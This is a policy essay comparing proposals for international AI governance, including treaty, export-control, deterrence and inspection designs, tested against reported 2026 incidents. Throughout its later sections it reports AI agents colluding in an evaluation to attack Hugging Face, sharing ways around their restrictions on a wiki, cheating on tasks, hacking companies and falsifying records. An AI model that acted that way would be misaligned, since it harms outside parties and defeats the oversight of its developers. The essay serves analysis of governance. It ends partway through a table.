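The idea of a treaty gained some prominent supporters in 2026, though they did not necessarily endorse this draft. In June, Miotti (2026) urged the United States in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* to pass a national ban and then pursue a treaty, as ControlAI proposes. He argued, as MIRI does, that governments can monitor chips and data centres, but warned that this could become impossible within a few years.

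Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, responded the next month in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that nobody can ban superintelligence because no test distinguishes it from current systems, or dangerous research from other research. He also repeats the objection that nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is doing. He thinks computers have no goals of their own, so governments should regulate what people do with AI.

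The MIRI draft has a better answer on data centres than Miotti's article because its inspectors would go inside and check the chips. For training, it also replaces the undefined line around superintelligence with a numerical threshold. Kaplan's objection remains strong for research, where Research Controls would have to decide case by case. The disagreement about goals is more fundamental, because if Kaplan is right, the main reason for the halt disappears and only the arguments from misuse and other harms remain.

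Those other arguments may attract more people. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an early October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The post also lists reasons other than misalignment to want a slowdown, including jobs, electricity use, inequality and cyberattacks. This fits Scher and colleagues' expectation that a halt could win supporters who don't share their main fear. But someone worried about electricity bills may not accept bans on research or military enforcement.

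Other supporters of a pause worry about what happens if no treaty arrives in time. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, favours a global pause lasting decades, which could be used for alignment research among other things, but opposes asking careful companies to stop on their own. If the race continues, Alexander would rather those companies got close to superintelligence first and then used their lead to do safety research with very advanced models. Scher and colleagues consider that approach an irresponsible gamble because early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to use.

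AI progress has also weakened an assumption behind the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not clearly capable enough to advance superintelligence research just by running, so they concentrated on training. They noted that it would be much harder to check what a finished model is doing. The draft builds on the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2026 post with the same title, written with a colleague, they describe groups of AI agents that cooperated that summer to cheat on tasks and obtain internet access. Such agents would be legal under the draft if their developers had trained them before it took effect. In August 2026, MIRI published a fellowship project on what the growing use of computation for running models means for training thresholds. A treaty signed now would probably need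 stricter rules for running existing models, which Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid by halting development earlier.

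## Designs built first against misuse

A halt on training would not stop people from misusing existing models. Other planners think the most urgent danger is powerful AI in the hands of terrorists, criminals or hostile states, so they want governments to cooperate first on controlling who gets chips, models and accounts. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks with China would aim to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

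Two earlier designs describe how such controls could work. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its allies use their control of the chip supply to build a regime that most countries could join. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed that great powers keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists, as they do with uranium. Both texts recognize possible catastrophes other than misuse, but the regime in *Chips for Peace* depends on the power to withhold chips, and the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* is almost entirely about access.

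### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, adapted the name "Chips for Peace" from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech to the United Nations. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the cost of regulation, and the controls on non-members would reduce what a country could gain by staying out.

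The United States and its democratic allies would form the core because they can exclude others. O'Keefe estimates that they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Most countries that accepted the commitments could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could, but concedes that the regime would be much weaker without China if China built an independent chip industry.

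Governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing to identify who might be training a frontier model. Those models would then be tested for dangerous capabilities, and any without them would fall outside the regime. Members would also coordinate export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and might extend them to cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. O'Keefe compares the early stage to COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Formal procedures could later stop the most powerful members from acting alone.

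A central organisation would publish standards, and members would write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts could inspect members, as the IAEA does, and members could review one another, as in the FATF. Influential governments would also use their intelligence services, police and diplomats to detect lapses and press for corrections. A member that broke the rules could lose its membership, and would then lose access to frontier hardware and software.

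In return, members that would otherwise gain little from AI could choose from benefits such as cheap access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to take the lead in saying what would make membership attractive. However, a country could accept chips or model weights and then leave. Access to a model on someone else's servers is easier to withdraw, but it leaves the country more dependent on its supplier. Belfield's "NPT for AI" offers a similar bargain, with chips as the reward for certified regulation.

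### Chips, weights and customers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that threats can restrain great powers, which have a lot to lose, but not terrorist groups and small pariah states. They argue that governments have to limit what these "rogue actors" are able to do. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when their paper appeared.

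Hendrycks and colleagues argue, much as Scher and colleagues do, that attackers will keep the advantage in biology and in attacks on infrastructure even when defenders have AI too. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, although its members had limited expertise. AI could supply the expertise that such groups lack. Attackers also benefit because many power and water systems run old software that their operators cannot easily update.

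Governments would require chip sellers to get a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. Smugglers would face fines, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

Chips could also report their own location. A trusted server sends a signal and times the reply. If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in the 1 millisecond available each way. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up. A chip in the wrong country could then shut down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

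Hendrycks and colleagues would require companies to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not from the most capable states. They think that keeping out a superpower could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. It could also make a rival suspect a bid for dominance. They worry more about a dangerous model that anyone can download than about one that a rival superpower steals. Hausenloy and colleagues, by contrast, wanted their consortium to have security like that of a nuclear weapons programme.

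Companies would also check their customers, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get help that an anonymous new account could not. Models would refuse dangerous requests, and filters would screen both questions and answers. If an identity check, a refusal and a filter each independently stopped 90% of dangerous requests, one in a thousand would get through (0.1³). The real share would probably be higher, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past the others.

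These protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, since users can remove the safeguards and run the model privately. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want countries to agree never to release the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. They do not name an inspector for this rule. A public release would be easy to notice but impossible to reverse.

Under the plan, national agencies would track the chips, and no new organisation would be created. Countries that take part would mainly gain protection from terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure nuclear material and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. They expect China to guard its chips because, as with those weapons, no great power gains when terrorists get them.

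### Allied access and talks with China

In 2026 the heads of AI companies proposed access control among allied countries. At the G7 summit in June, Amodei called for cooperation on structured access to frontier models, trade in chips and components that excludes China, and defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioterrorism, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The lunch at which he spoke produced no binding commitments, according to Constantin's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026).

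On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign use of its Fable and Mythos models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. Allied governments saw how suddenly they could lose access. G7 leaders then discussed giving access to "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. The partners could use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. The plan would offer allies benefits similar to those in O'Keefe's proposal, apparently without a shared duty to regulate.

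Amodei's coalition would exclude China, but other proposals against misuse need its help. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) recommends narrow talks between the United States and China on the most extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. The two countries could compare ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses without revealing the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. Singer rejects any US sale of better chips to China in return for safety commitments.

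MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe an arrangement in which technical experts from the US and Chinese governments would meet regularly to discuss cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage infrastructure. The governments would share their methods for testing models and reducing risks. There would be no chip tracking or inspections, and neither side would make binding promises, so there would be no violations to punish. The meetings would not cover export controls, Chinese access to American models or pressure on China's open-source developers.

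MacCarthy and Schonander chose this modest design partly because of the 2024 Geneva talks. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion shifted towards trade. MacCarthy and Schonander hope that regular contact will build enough trust for the two governments to discuss firm limits later.

### Export control as an international function

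Export controls on AI already exist, but the United States writes the most important ones alone. President Biden's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have covered advanced chips and the storage of advanced model weights. It divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small group of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

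In November 2026 the same administration tightened the controls. Companies had been able to rent restricted chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau set out to close this gap (BIS, 2026). Data centres now fall under licensing rules if they provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

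A single government can change its rules quickly when it finds a gap. But the five countries had no vote on the rule, and it gives them no share of AI's benefits in return. O'Keefe's proposal would make export control an international function. Members would agree on the controls together, and countries could earn access by regulating. Changes would be slower because members would have to negotiate each one.

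Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Controls on large stocks of chips can limit how many copies a criminal runs or how far a hostile state develops the model, but they do much less to stop someone who needs only one copy.

### Where the safety work goes

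O'Keefe would require members to hold their frontier developers to common standards against both misuse and loss of control as a condition of membership. O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows what those standards should contain, because the usual training methods depend on people being able to judge a model's behaviour, which gets harder as the behaviour becomes more complicated. The regime would have no laboratory to work on this problem, so companies, universities and national institutes would presumably do the research.

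Hendrycks and colleagues leave safety work mostly to developers. They want governments to test whether a model helps people make weapons, and they want developers to share liability when someone misuses a model to cause great harm. For loss of control, they suggest that a project automating AI research could limit its models' abilities, cut the system off from outside networks and monitor it continuously, but they don't propose an equivalent test or liability rule. These measures would slow the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead developers to neglect them.

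Their plan does address loss of control between countries. They describe three main ways it could happen and give each a different response.

| How people lose control | Main response |
|---|---|
| Someone deliberately releases a powerful AI agent without safeguards | Nonproliferation |
| Companies and armies come to depend on AI so heavily that nobody can switch it off | Legal duties for AI agents, and AI forecasts to help people decide |
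| Automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards | Deterrence through sabotage |

The last of these is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a whole population of AI systems recursively improves itself. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think people would probably lose control of a recursion run at full speed with today's safeguards.

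Hendrycks and colleagues call their answer Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a country tries to build a superintelligence, its rivals face a threat whether or not that country can control the system. They would spy on the project, secretly corrupt its training, attack its data centres or power plants with cyberweapons and, as a last resort, bomb them. Governments that expect this have a reason not to start. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing an emerging situation, not recommending attacks.

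This system includes inspections, but no international body requires them. A government could let rivals check that a data centre was serving only ordinary customers, giving them less reason to sabotage it. AI systems might eventually do the checking and report only whether the site had broken the limits. After a period of better relations, countries could jointly supervise a slow recursion and share its benefits. Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify who would run it.

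### The case for starting with access

Governments have controlled access to dangerous materials for decades. The Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinates exports of nuclear material and technology, and the Australia Group does similar work for chemical and biological weapons. Officials could adapt existing licensing systems for chips without first agreeing on how to make a superintelligence safe.

Rival governments also share an interest in stopping terrorists, so they can agree on this more easily than on measures that would slow their own companies. In a February 2026 statement from unofficial talks, American and Chinese biosecurity experts called the misuse of modern biology by non-state actors a challenge that no country can manage alone (NTI, 2026). This agreement has limits, however. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Bessent wanted to stop powerful models from spreading, while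 the Chinese ambassador appeared open to discussing a wider range of safety issues.

Checks against misuse are more feasible than checks against loss of control. Inspectors can count chips and companies can verify customers, but nobody has a trusted test of whether an advanced model will stay under control. This argument is strongest for controls on accounts and large stocks of chips, and weaker when the threat is a state that steals a model or people who use models that are already public.

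### When a trusted member loses control

Access controls keep AI away from people whom governments distrust, but by themselves they don't stop a trusted developer from building a system it cannot control. Two incidents in 2026 began inside OpenAI, which would have had plenty of chips under any of these designs. Imran Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents turned an abandoned German software wiki into a message board in the spring, posting about 18,000 times and sharing ways to get around their restrictions. The Hugging Face breach followed. Khalid points out that neither incident involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer.

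O'Keefe can reply that member governments would have to regulate companies like OpenAI, and that other members would check whether they did. But the scheme works best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith, and O'Keefe warns that these assumptions "may not hold". A government might be lenient towards companies it considers important to national security, or build frontier systems itself. Members could cut off a small country, but the United States, whose compliance matters most, would be hard to expel because the regime relies on American chips and companies.

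Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that MAIM applies to trusted countries too, since any rival that considers a project too dangerous can disable it. This covers careless developers as well as aggressive ones, and it doesn't depend on the developer's own government. But the rival has to notice the danger in time. Its spies may learn that a company is automating its research without learning whether the safeguards work, so the rival could attack a careful project or overlook a careless one. Sabotage also becomes much less useful once a system has copied itself elsewhere. And if the rival is racing too, it may accept the same risk instead of starting a conflict.

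The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would help in a smaller way, by including techniques for aligning and containing models. These could benefit a developer that wants to be careful but lacks a good method. The US and Chinese governments have also considered notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). A prompt warning could help the other country protect itself and keep it from mistaking an accident for an attack.

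## Why the proposals assign the same function differently

In some of the designs, an international agency inspects developers. In others, the developers' own government inspects them, and one design relies partly on the spies of rival states. The table lists fourteen designs in order of date. "Implied" marks an entry that is not stated in a design but follows from the rest of it.

| Design | Threat put first | Who inspects | Who does safety research | Who sets standards | Who can stop a project |
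|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Misuse and accidents together | Governance Organization, perhaps | AI Safety Project | Governance Organization | Nobody, unless the Organization gains control of licences or inputs |
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Existential risk from superintelligence | International authority | Developers | Not stated | The authority, by limiting deployment |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Accidents and misuse together | National regulators, which an international body audits | Developers and others (implied) | The international body | National regulators, by refusing a licence |
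| Bengio's network, 2023 | Rogue AI | Nobody, for developers outside the network | The network | An umbrella body for members, another body for all countries | Nobody, outside the network |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, 2023 | Loss of control | Member states, through cloud providers | The consortium | The consortium (implied) | Member states, by blocking large training runs |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence beyond control | International commission, and countries checking one another | GUARD, the joint laboratory | National law, with international oversight | National governments |
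| O'Keefe, 2024 | Several, with access controls against misuse | A central organisation or fellow members | Companies and institutes (implied) | The central organisation | National governments; members can also cut off chips |
| Belfield, 2024 | Misuse | National regulators, which an international agency monitors | National safety institutes | The agency, through summits | National regulators |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | Misuse by terrorists and rogue states | National agencies; rivals' spies for large projects | Developers | National governments (implied) | Rival states, by sabotage |
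| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Malicious use and malfunction together | Network of safety institutes | The institutes (implied) | The institutes (implied) | The network |
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | Economic and security weakness, and untrustworthy AI | Its own advisory boards | The institution | The institution, for itself | Its member states, for its own projects |
| MIRI, 2025 | Misaligned superintelligence | An international technical body | Universities, companies and institutes (implied) | The technical body, subject to two vetoes | The technical body, subject to two vetoes |
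| Amodei, 2026 | Cyber and biological misuse, and loss of control | Evaluators inside companies | Developers (implied) | US government | US government |
| Standards Authority, 2026 | Dangerous capabilities (implied) | Auditors that it certifies | Developers (implied) | The Authority | Not yet set out |

Only five of the fourteen proposals create an international laboratory for safety research. The proposals differ on inspection partly because their authors feared different threats. Belfield, and Hendrycks and colleagues, start from misuse and leave companies mainly to their own governments. OpenAI's founders and MIRI start from superintelligence and send international inspectors to the developer. In the other proposals the link is weak. Hausenloy and colleagues feared loss of control as much as anyone, but gave their consortium no inspectors. Much of the remaining variation comes from disagreements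 about governments, conflicts of interest and the use of compute as a measure.

### Trusting the host government

Most leading developers are American or Chinese, so the choice of inspector depends largely on whether those two governments would check their own companies honestly. Trager and colleagues think they could, provided that outsiders audit the regulators. MIRI would put an American and a Chinese inspector in the same facility.

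There is a good practical case for relying on the host government, which can enter a building, punish a company and keep the company's secrets. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be highly difficult, though they think it may be feasible among states with smaller rivalries. The IAEA also provides a nuclear precedent. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six governance arrangements and finds that the IAEA's divides authority most clearly. The agency verifies what states do with nuclear material, while national regulators keep control of reactor safety.

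How far the host state can be trusted depends on the threat. It is a fairly safe choice against criminals and terrorists, because its own hospitals and ministries are among their targets. If its government is itself misusing AI, its regulator is useless as an inspector. Loss of control falls in between, because the host state wants to avoid an accident but would bear only part of the damage.

Some planners also distrust the host because it might slide into dictatorship. Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, proposes a single international project with a monopoly, partly to reduce that risk in the leading country. The project is modeled on Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. On this view, it would be a mistake to let the leading state inspect its own national champion, because control of that company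 might tempt the state toward dictatorship.

Events in 2026 gave the sceptics some evidence. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no US federal law clearly requires a company to report when its agents break out of a test. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test.

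California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both, calls the veto a mistake. Newsom may have had good reasons for it, but the state that hosts much of the industry ended up with a rule too narrow to cover the best-known breakout.

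These are gaps in the law rather than dishonesty. No known case from 2026 involves a host regulator that understood a danger and concealed it. Trager and colleagues could answer that certification exists to close such gaps, but that works only if the standards mention breakouts.

The European Union went further, although OpenAI is not based there. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all is disputed. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents by effects such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside this definition. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents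 may not be. The EU only buys OpenAI's products, but it still investigated the company, much as Trager and colleagues hoped importing countries would use access to their markets.

Host governments can also change their minds about which threat matters. British ministers set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 without legislation. Rost notes that its mandate shifted twice in 15 months, leaving it with a narrower focus on national security and a new name, the AI Security Institute. The institute cannot compel a company to provide a model, and it cannot block a release. The United States has withdrawn from joint testing commitments. Belfield's agency and the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would both build on such institutes. A treaty could give them the missing legal powers, but a government that stopped caring about loss of control could still assign its institute other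 work.

### Research and inspection in one body

Ho and colleagues put safety research and compliance monitoring in separate organisations. Miotti's 2023 treaty gives both to one agency, and Belfield's national institutes would test models as well as study them. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" tend to combine research and monitoring. Hatz found that the functions they borrow from the IAEA include standards, technical research, safeguards, cooperation and the promotion of safe use.

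The IAEA works in all these areas, but its powers differ greatly between them. Its safeguards rest on agreements that bind states under international law. The agency keeps accounts of a country's nuclear material and checks them with seals, cameras and routine inspections. It can also begin a special inspection when its information is insufficient, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

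The agency's safety standards, on subjects such as reactor design and radiation doses, are largely advisory. They bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. Otherwise, each government decides whether to write them into law. IAEA experts review the safety of a power plant when the government invites them. Separate departments do the two kinds of work under one director general.

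Governments have twice had strong reasons to make international nuclear safety inspections compulsory. In 1986 the Chernobyl accident spread fallout across Europe, and the Soviet Union acknowledged it only after a Swedish power station detected radiation. States then agreed to notify one another of accidents that could affect other countries, and in 1994 they adopted a convention under which they review one another's safety reports. They did not agree to compulsory inspections. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano proposed safety reviews at reactors the agency would choose at random. Member states kept the reviews voluntary.

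The IAEA's safeguards are compulsory because governments were suspicious of one another, while its safety reviews are advisory because governments assumed that each country wants its reactors to be safe and may need help. In AI, the nearest equivalent of the problem that safeguards address is misuse by a state, and loss of control in a well-meaning country corresponds to the problem that safety reviews address. Compulsory international inspections to prevent loss of control would therefore require a power that the IAEA does not have over reactor safety.

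OpenAI's leaders were in this position in 2023 and again in July 2026. On the second occasion, Altman cited the IAEA, aviation rules and financial standards as models for a forum that would guard against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", as SiliconANGLE reported. IAEA safeguards have little to do with commercial pressure on safety. The aviation system, in which outsiders audit national safety regulators, is closer to what Altman described.

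The nuclear example shows that one organisation can run binding checks and advisory standards side by side for decades, provided that different staff do each job and states know which kind of visit they are receiving. It does not prove that advisory standards would be enough for AI. Although a reactor can contaminate a continent, it cannot copy itself to another site, so planners who fear a superintelligence can reasonably ask for more than governments accepted for nuclear power.

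The US Atomic Energy Commission is a less encouraging example of combining jobs. Congress created it in 1946, and it ran the country's nuclear weapons programme. From 1954 the law also required it to promote private nuclear power and license the plants. By the early 1970s many critics thought its regulators were too lenient towards an industry their colleagues were promoting.

The most damaging dispute concerned the emergency cooling systems that should stop a reactor core from melting. At public hearings, scientists from the commission's own laboratories questioned its cooling rules. The division that developed reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research, and the regulators complained that it neglected their questions.

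The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Reactor development and weapons went to an energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The conflict of interest was one reason for the split. Another was the oil crisis, which made Congress and the White House want a single agency to develop all kinds of energy.

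Congress separated inspection from building and promotion but kept it together with safety research. The same act gave the new regulator its own research office so that it could check the industry's claims without depending on the developers' laboratories.

By that test, the AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues could belong to the same institution as inspectors, as long as it did not build frontier systems. The consortium in *Taking control* fails because it would develop the strongest systems while certifying everyone else's regulators. Miotti's treaty agency comes close to failing because it would judge its own readiness to build. Belfield's allied partnership is a less obvious problem. The American government would help train frontier models there and American regulators would presumably inspect them, an arrangement roughly like the Atomic Energy Commission's in the 1960s.

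The 1974 split also gave the new regulator no general authority over weapons plants, which continued to regulate themselves. Some AI proposals leave a similar gap. Trager and colleagues, for example, exempt military AI from their scheme.

The American case cannot show whether an AI inspector that builds nothing would know enough. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without knowing as much as the people who run the plant. Rost argues that verifying an AI system's capabilities is different because the inspector has to be about as capable as the system, and because a test can reveal a capability but cannot prove its absence. If that is right, AI inspectors need to do more research than nuclear ones, and separating inspection from building would have greater drawbacks.

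The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was a small trial of the combination. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another safety organisation to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they analysed more than a thousand records of the agents' actions and reasoning and ran their own experiments, work that an ordinary auditor could hardly have done.

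The investigators were not fully independent, however. OpenAI set the dates that the inquiry covered and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they noted any other removals that were important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used free model access worth roughly $400,000. It also disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected judgement calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. This pressure came from METR's need for the company's permission and had little to do with doing research. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have much less reason to be tactful.

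### One threshold for two threats

About half of the designs use training compute, at least in part, to decide which projects to cover. Belfield favors this partly because international governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Two events in 2026 show that a body would need to cover much more.

On 8 July OpenAI started a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, though early accounts said they wanted the hidden answers to the test.

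Any plausible threshold would have covered OpenAI. But the agents did the damage while the company was testing models it had already trained, so a body that monitored only training would not have been monitoring the company at that point.

The other event, a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, had no single developer behind it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the rise on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In its assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC had judged it almost certain that most groups below the level of highly capable states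 would use or adapt existing models.

No government had adopted any of the fourteen designs when these events happened. The next table lists the bodies that would have been responsible for acting if governments had adopted them. It lists "nobody" where bodies might only have volunteered to help.

| Design | Before the July breach | During or after it | The autumn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Nobody for certain, since monitoring is optional | Nobody | Nobody |
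| OpenAI's founders | The authority, through audits and tests | The authority afterwards, by limiting deployment | Nobody, since countries handle weaker models |
| Trager and colleagues | The national regulator, when licensing the developer | The national regulator afterwards (implied) | The national regulator, by controlling access to licensed models |
| Bengio's network | Nobody | The network during it, with defensive AI (implied) | The network during them, with defensive AI (implied) |
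| Hausenloy and colleagues | Member states, by blocking the training run | Nobody | Member states, by blocking the training of strong models |
| *A Narrow Path* | National licensing bodies, with the commission checking | National licensing bodies afterwards (implied) | National licensing bodies, before training |
| O'Keefe | National regulators, with other members checking | Members afterwards, by penalising a lax government | Governments, by controlling chips and perhaps risky weights |
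| Belfield | The national regulator, before training | The national regulator afterwards (implied) | The national regulator, through tests before release |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody, though rivals might sabotage the project | Nobody | National agencies and companies, by controlling chips and checking customers |
| Scholefield and colleagues | The institutes, through audits | The institutes afterwards, by ordering a pause | The institutes, through audits of models above the threshold |
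| Centre for Future Generations | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| MIRI | The technical body, by preventing the training | Nobody, if the models already existed | Nobody, if the models already existed |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators during it, the government afterwards (implied) | The US government, by blocking unsafe releases |
| Standards Authority | Nobody, since its tests concern releases | The Authority afterwards, through incident reports | Auditors, through tests before release |

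Nine of the designs would have given someone a responsibility before the July breach, but that count overstates how much they would have helped. The proposals from Hausenloy and colleagues and from MIRI would have prevented it by stopping OpenAI from training such models at all. In most of the others, a regulator reviews plans before training, which may be months before the kind of evaluation that went wrong. Such a review would have helped only if it covered how the developer isolates its tests. The licence that Trager and colleagues describe apparently would not cover this. *A Narrow Path* comes closer, because it would have countries forbid AI systems that can break out of their environment.

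Very few designs include a way to respond to the breach itself. The agents sent their first messages on the evening of 8 July, nearly three days before the attack began, which was long enough for somebody to intervene. Amodei's evaluators would have been in the building, and officials could also have used the kill switch in *Taking control*, which is not in the table.

Even an on-site inspector would have struggled. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. In about 7% of the agents' records that it evaluated, the agents had successfully falsified passages, all on a small scale. A duty to act during such an event would probably depend on automatic monitoring that can halt agents, with inspectors checking beforehand that it works.

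Duties that apply after a breach are easier to write, but several proposals still lack them. METR's team arrived on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack, at OpenAI's invitation. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

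For the autumn attacks, nearly every duty in the table falls on someone who handles a model before the attacker gets it. Tests before release could have caught a dangerous commercial model, and customer checks could have made resale harder. Neither measure would have done much about an open model that people had already downloaded, particularly one from a country outside the scheme or one small enough to fall below the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule against publishing weights, but it concerns virology, so it would not stop the release of a cheap model that helps with hacking.

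Designers can fairly defend this gap because an international AI body might add little. National cyber agencies already respond to attacks, and the NCSC says that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, that the weaknesses are not new, and that current tools are noisy enough to detect easily. This argument could weaken, because the agency also warns that future tools may be stealthier, and one of its senior technical officers expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

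A single threshold can still work for both threats if it triggers different duties for each. Belfield's plan already does some of this, since it would require the same developers to assess risks before training and undergo independent tests before release. To cover the July breach, the plan would also need rules for companies' internal use of powerful models between those two checks. To cover the autumn attacks, it would have to apply to models well below the frontier, so the regulator would lose the advantage of overseeing only a handful of companies.

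Another approach is to monitor how people and agents use models, however much computation was used to train them. In *Signals in the Noise*, published two weeks before the July breach, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) draw on 14 interviews with specialists in fields such as AI security and nonproliferation intelligence. They propose an international monitor for loss of control that would be independent of developers and work mainly from public evidence. They argue that capability increasingly comes from computation during use, so a frontier agent's reasoning has to pass through a small number of cloud providers, and that this traffic is the most reliable place to detect an agent that is out of control.

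This monitoring would have been of limited help in July, when the agents were running inside the developer's own systems, though the break-in left traces at Hugging Face. It would work better against some of the autumn attackers, because people who buy resold access to a commercial model still send their requests through its provider. Bollinger and colleagues accept that outsiders see less as agents move from the cloud to local machines. Their monitor would largely miss an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer, and no training threshold would apply to that attacker either.

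## Which functions governments have accepted since 2023

No government has adopted any of the fourteen designs, but governments have built parts of several. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found that only a few of the eight functions they listed were under way. The table shows the status of those eight functions in early December 2026.

| Function | What exists | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
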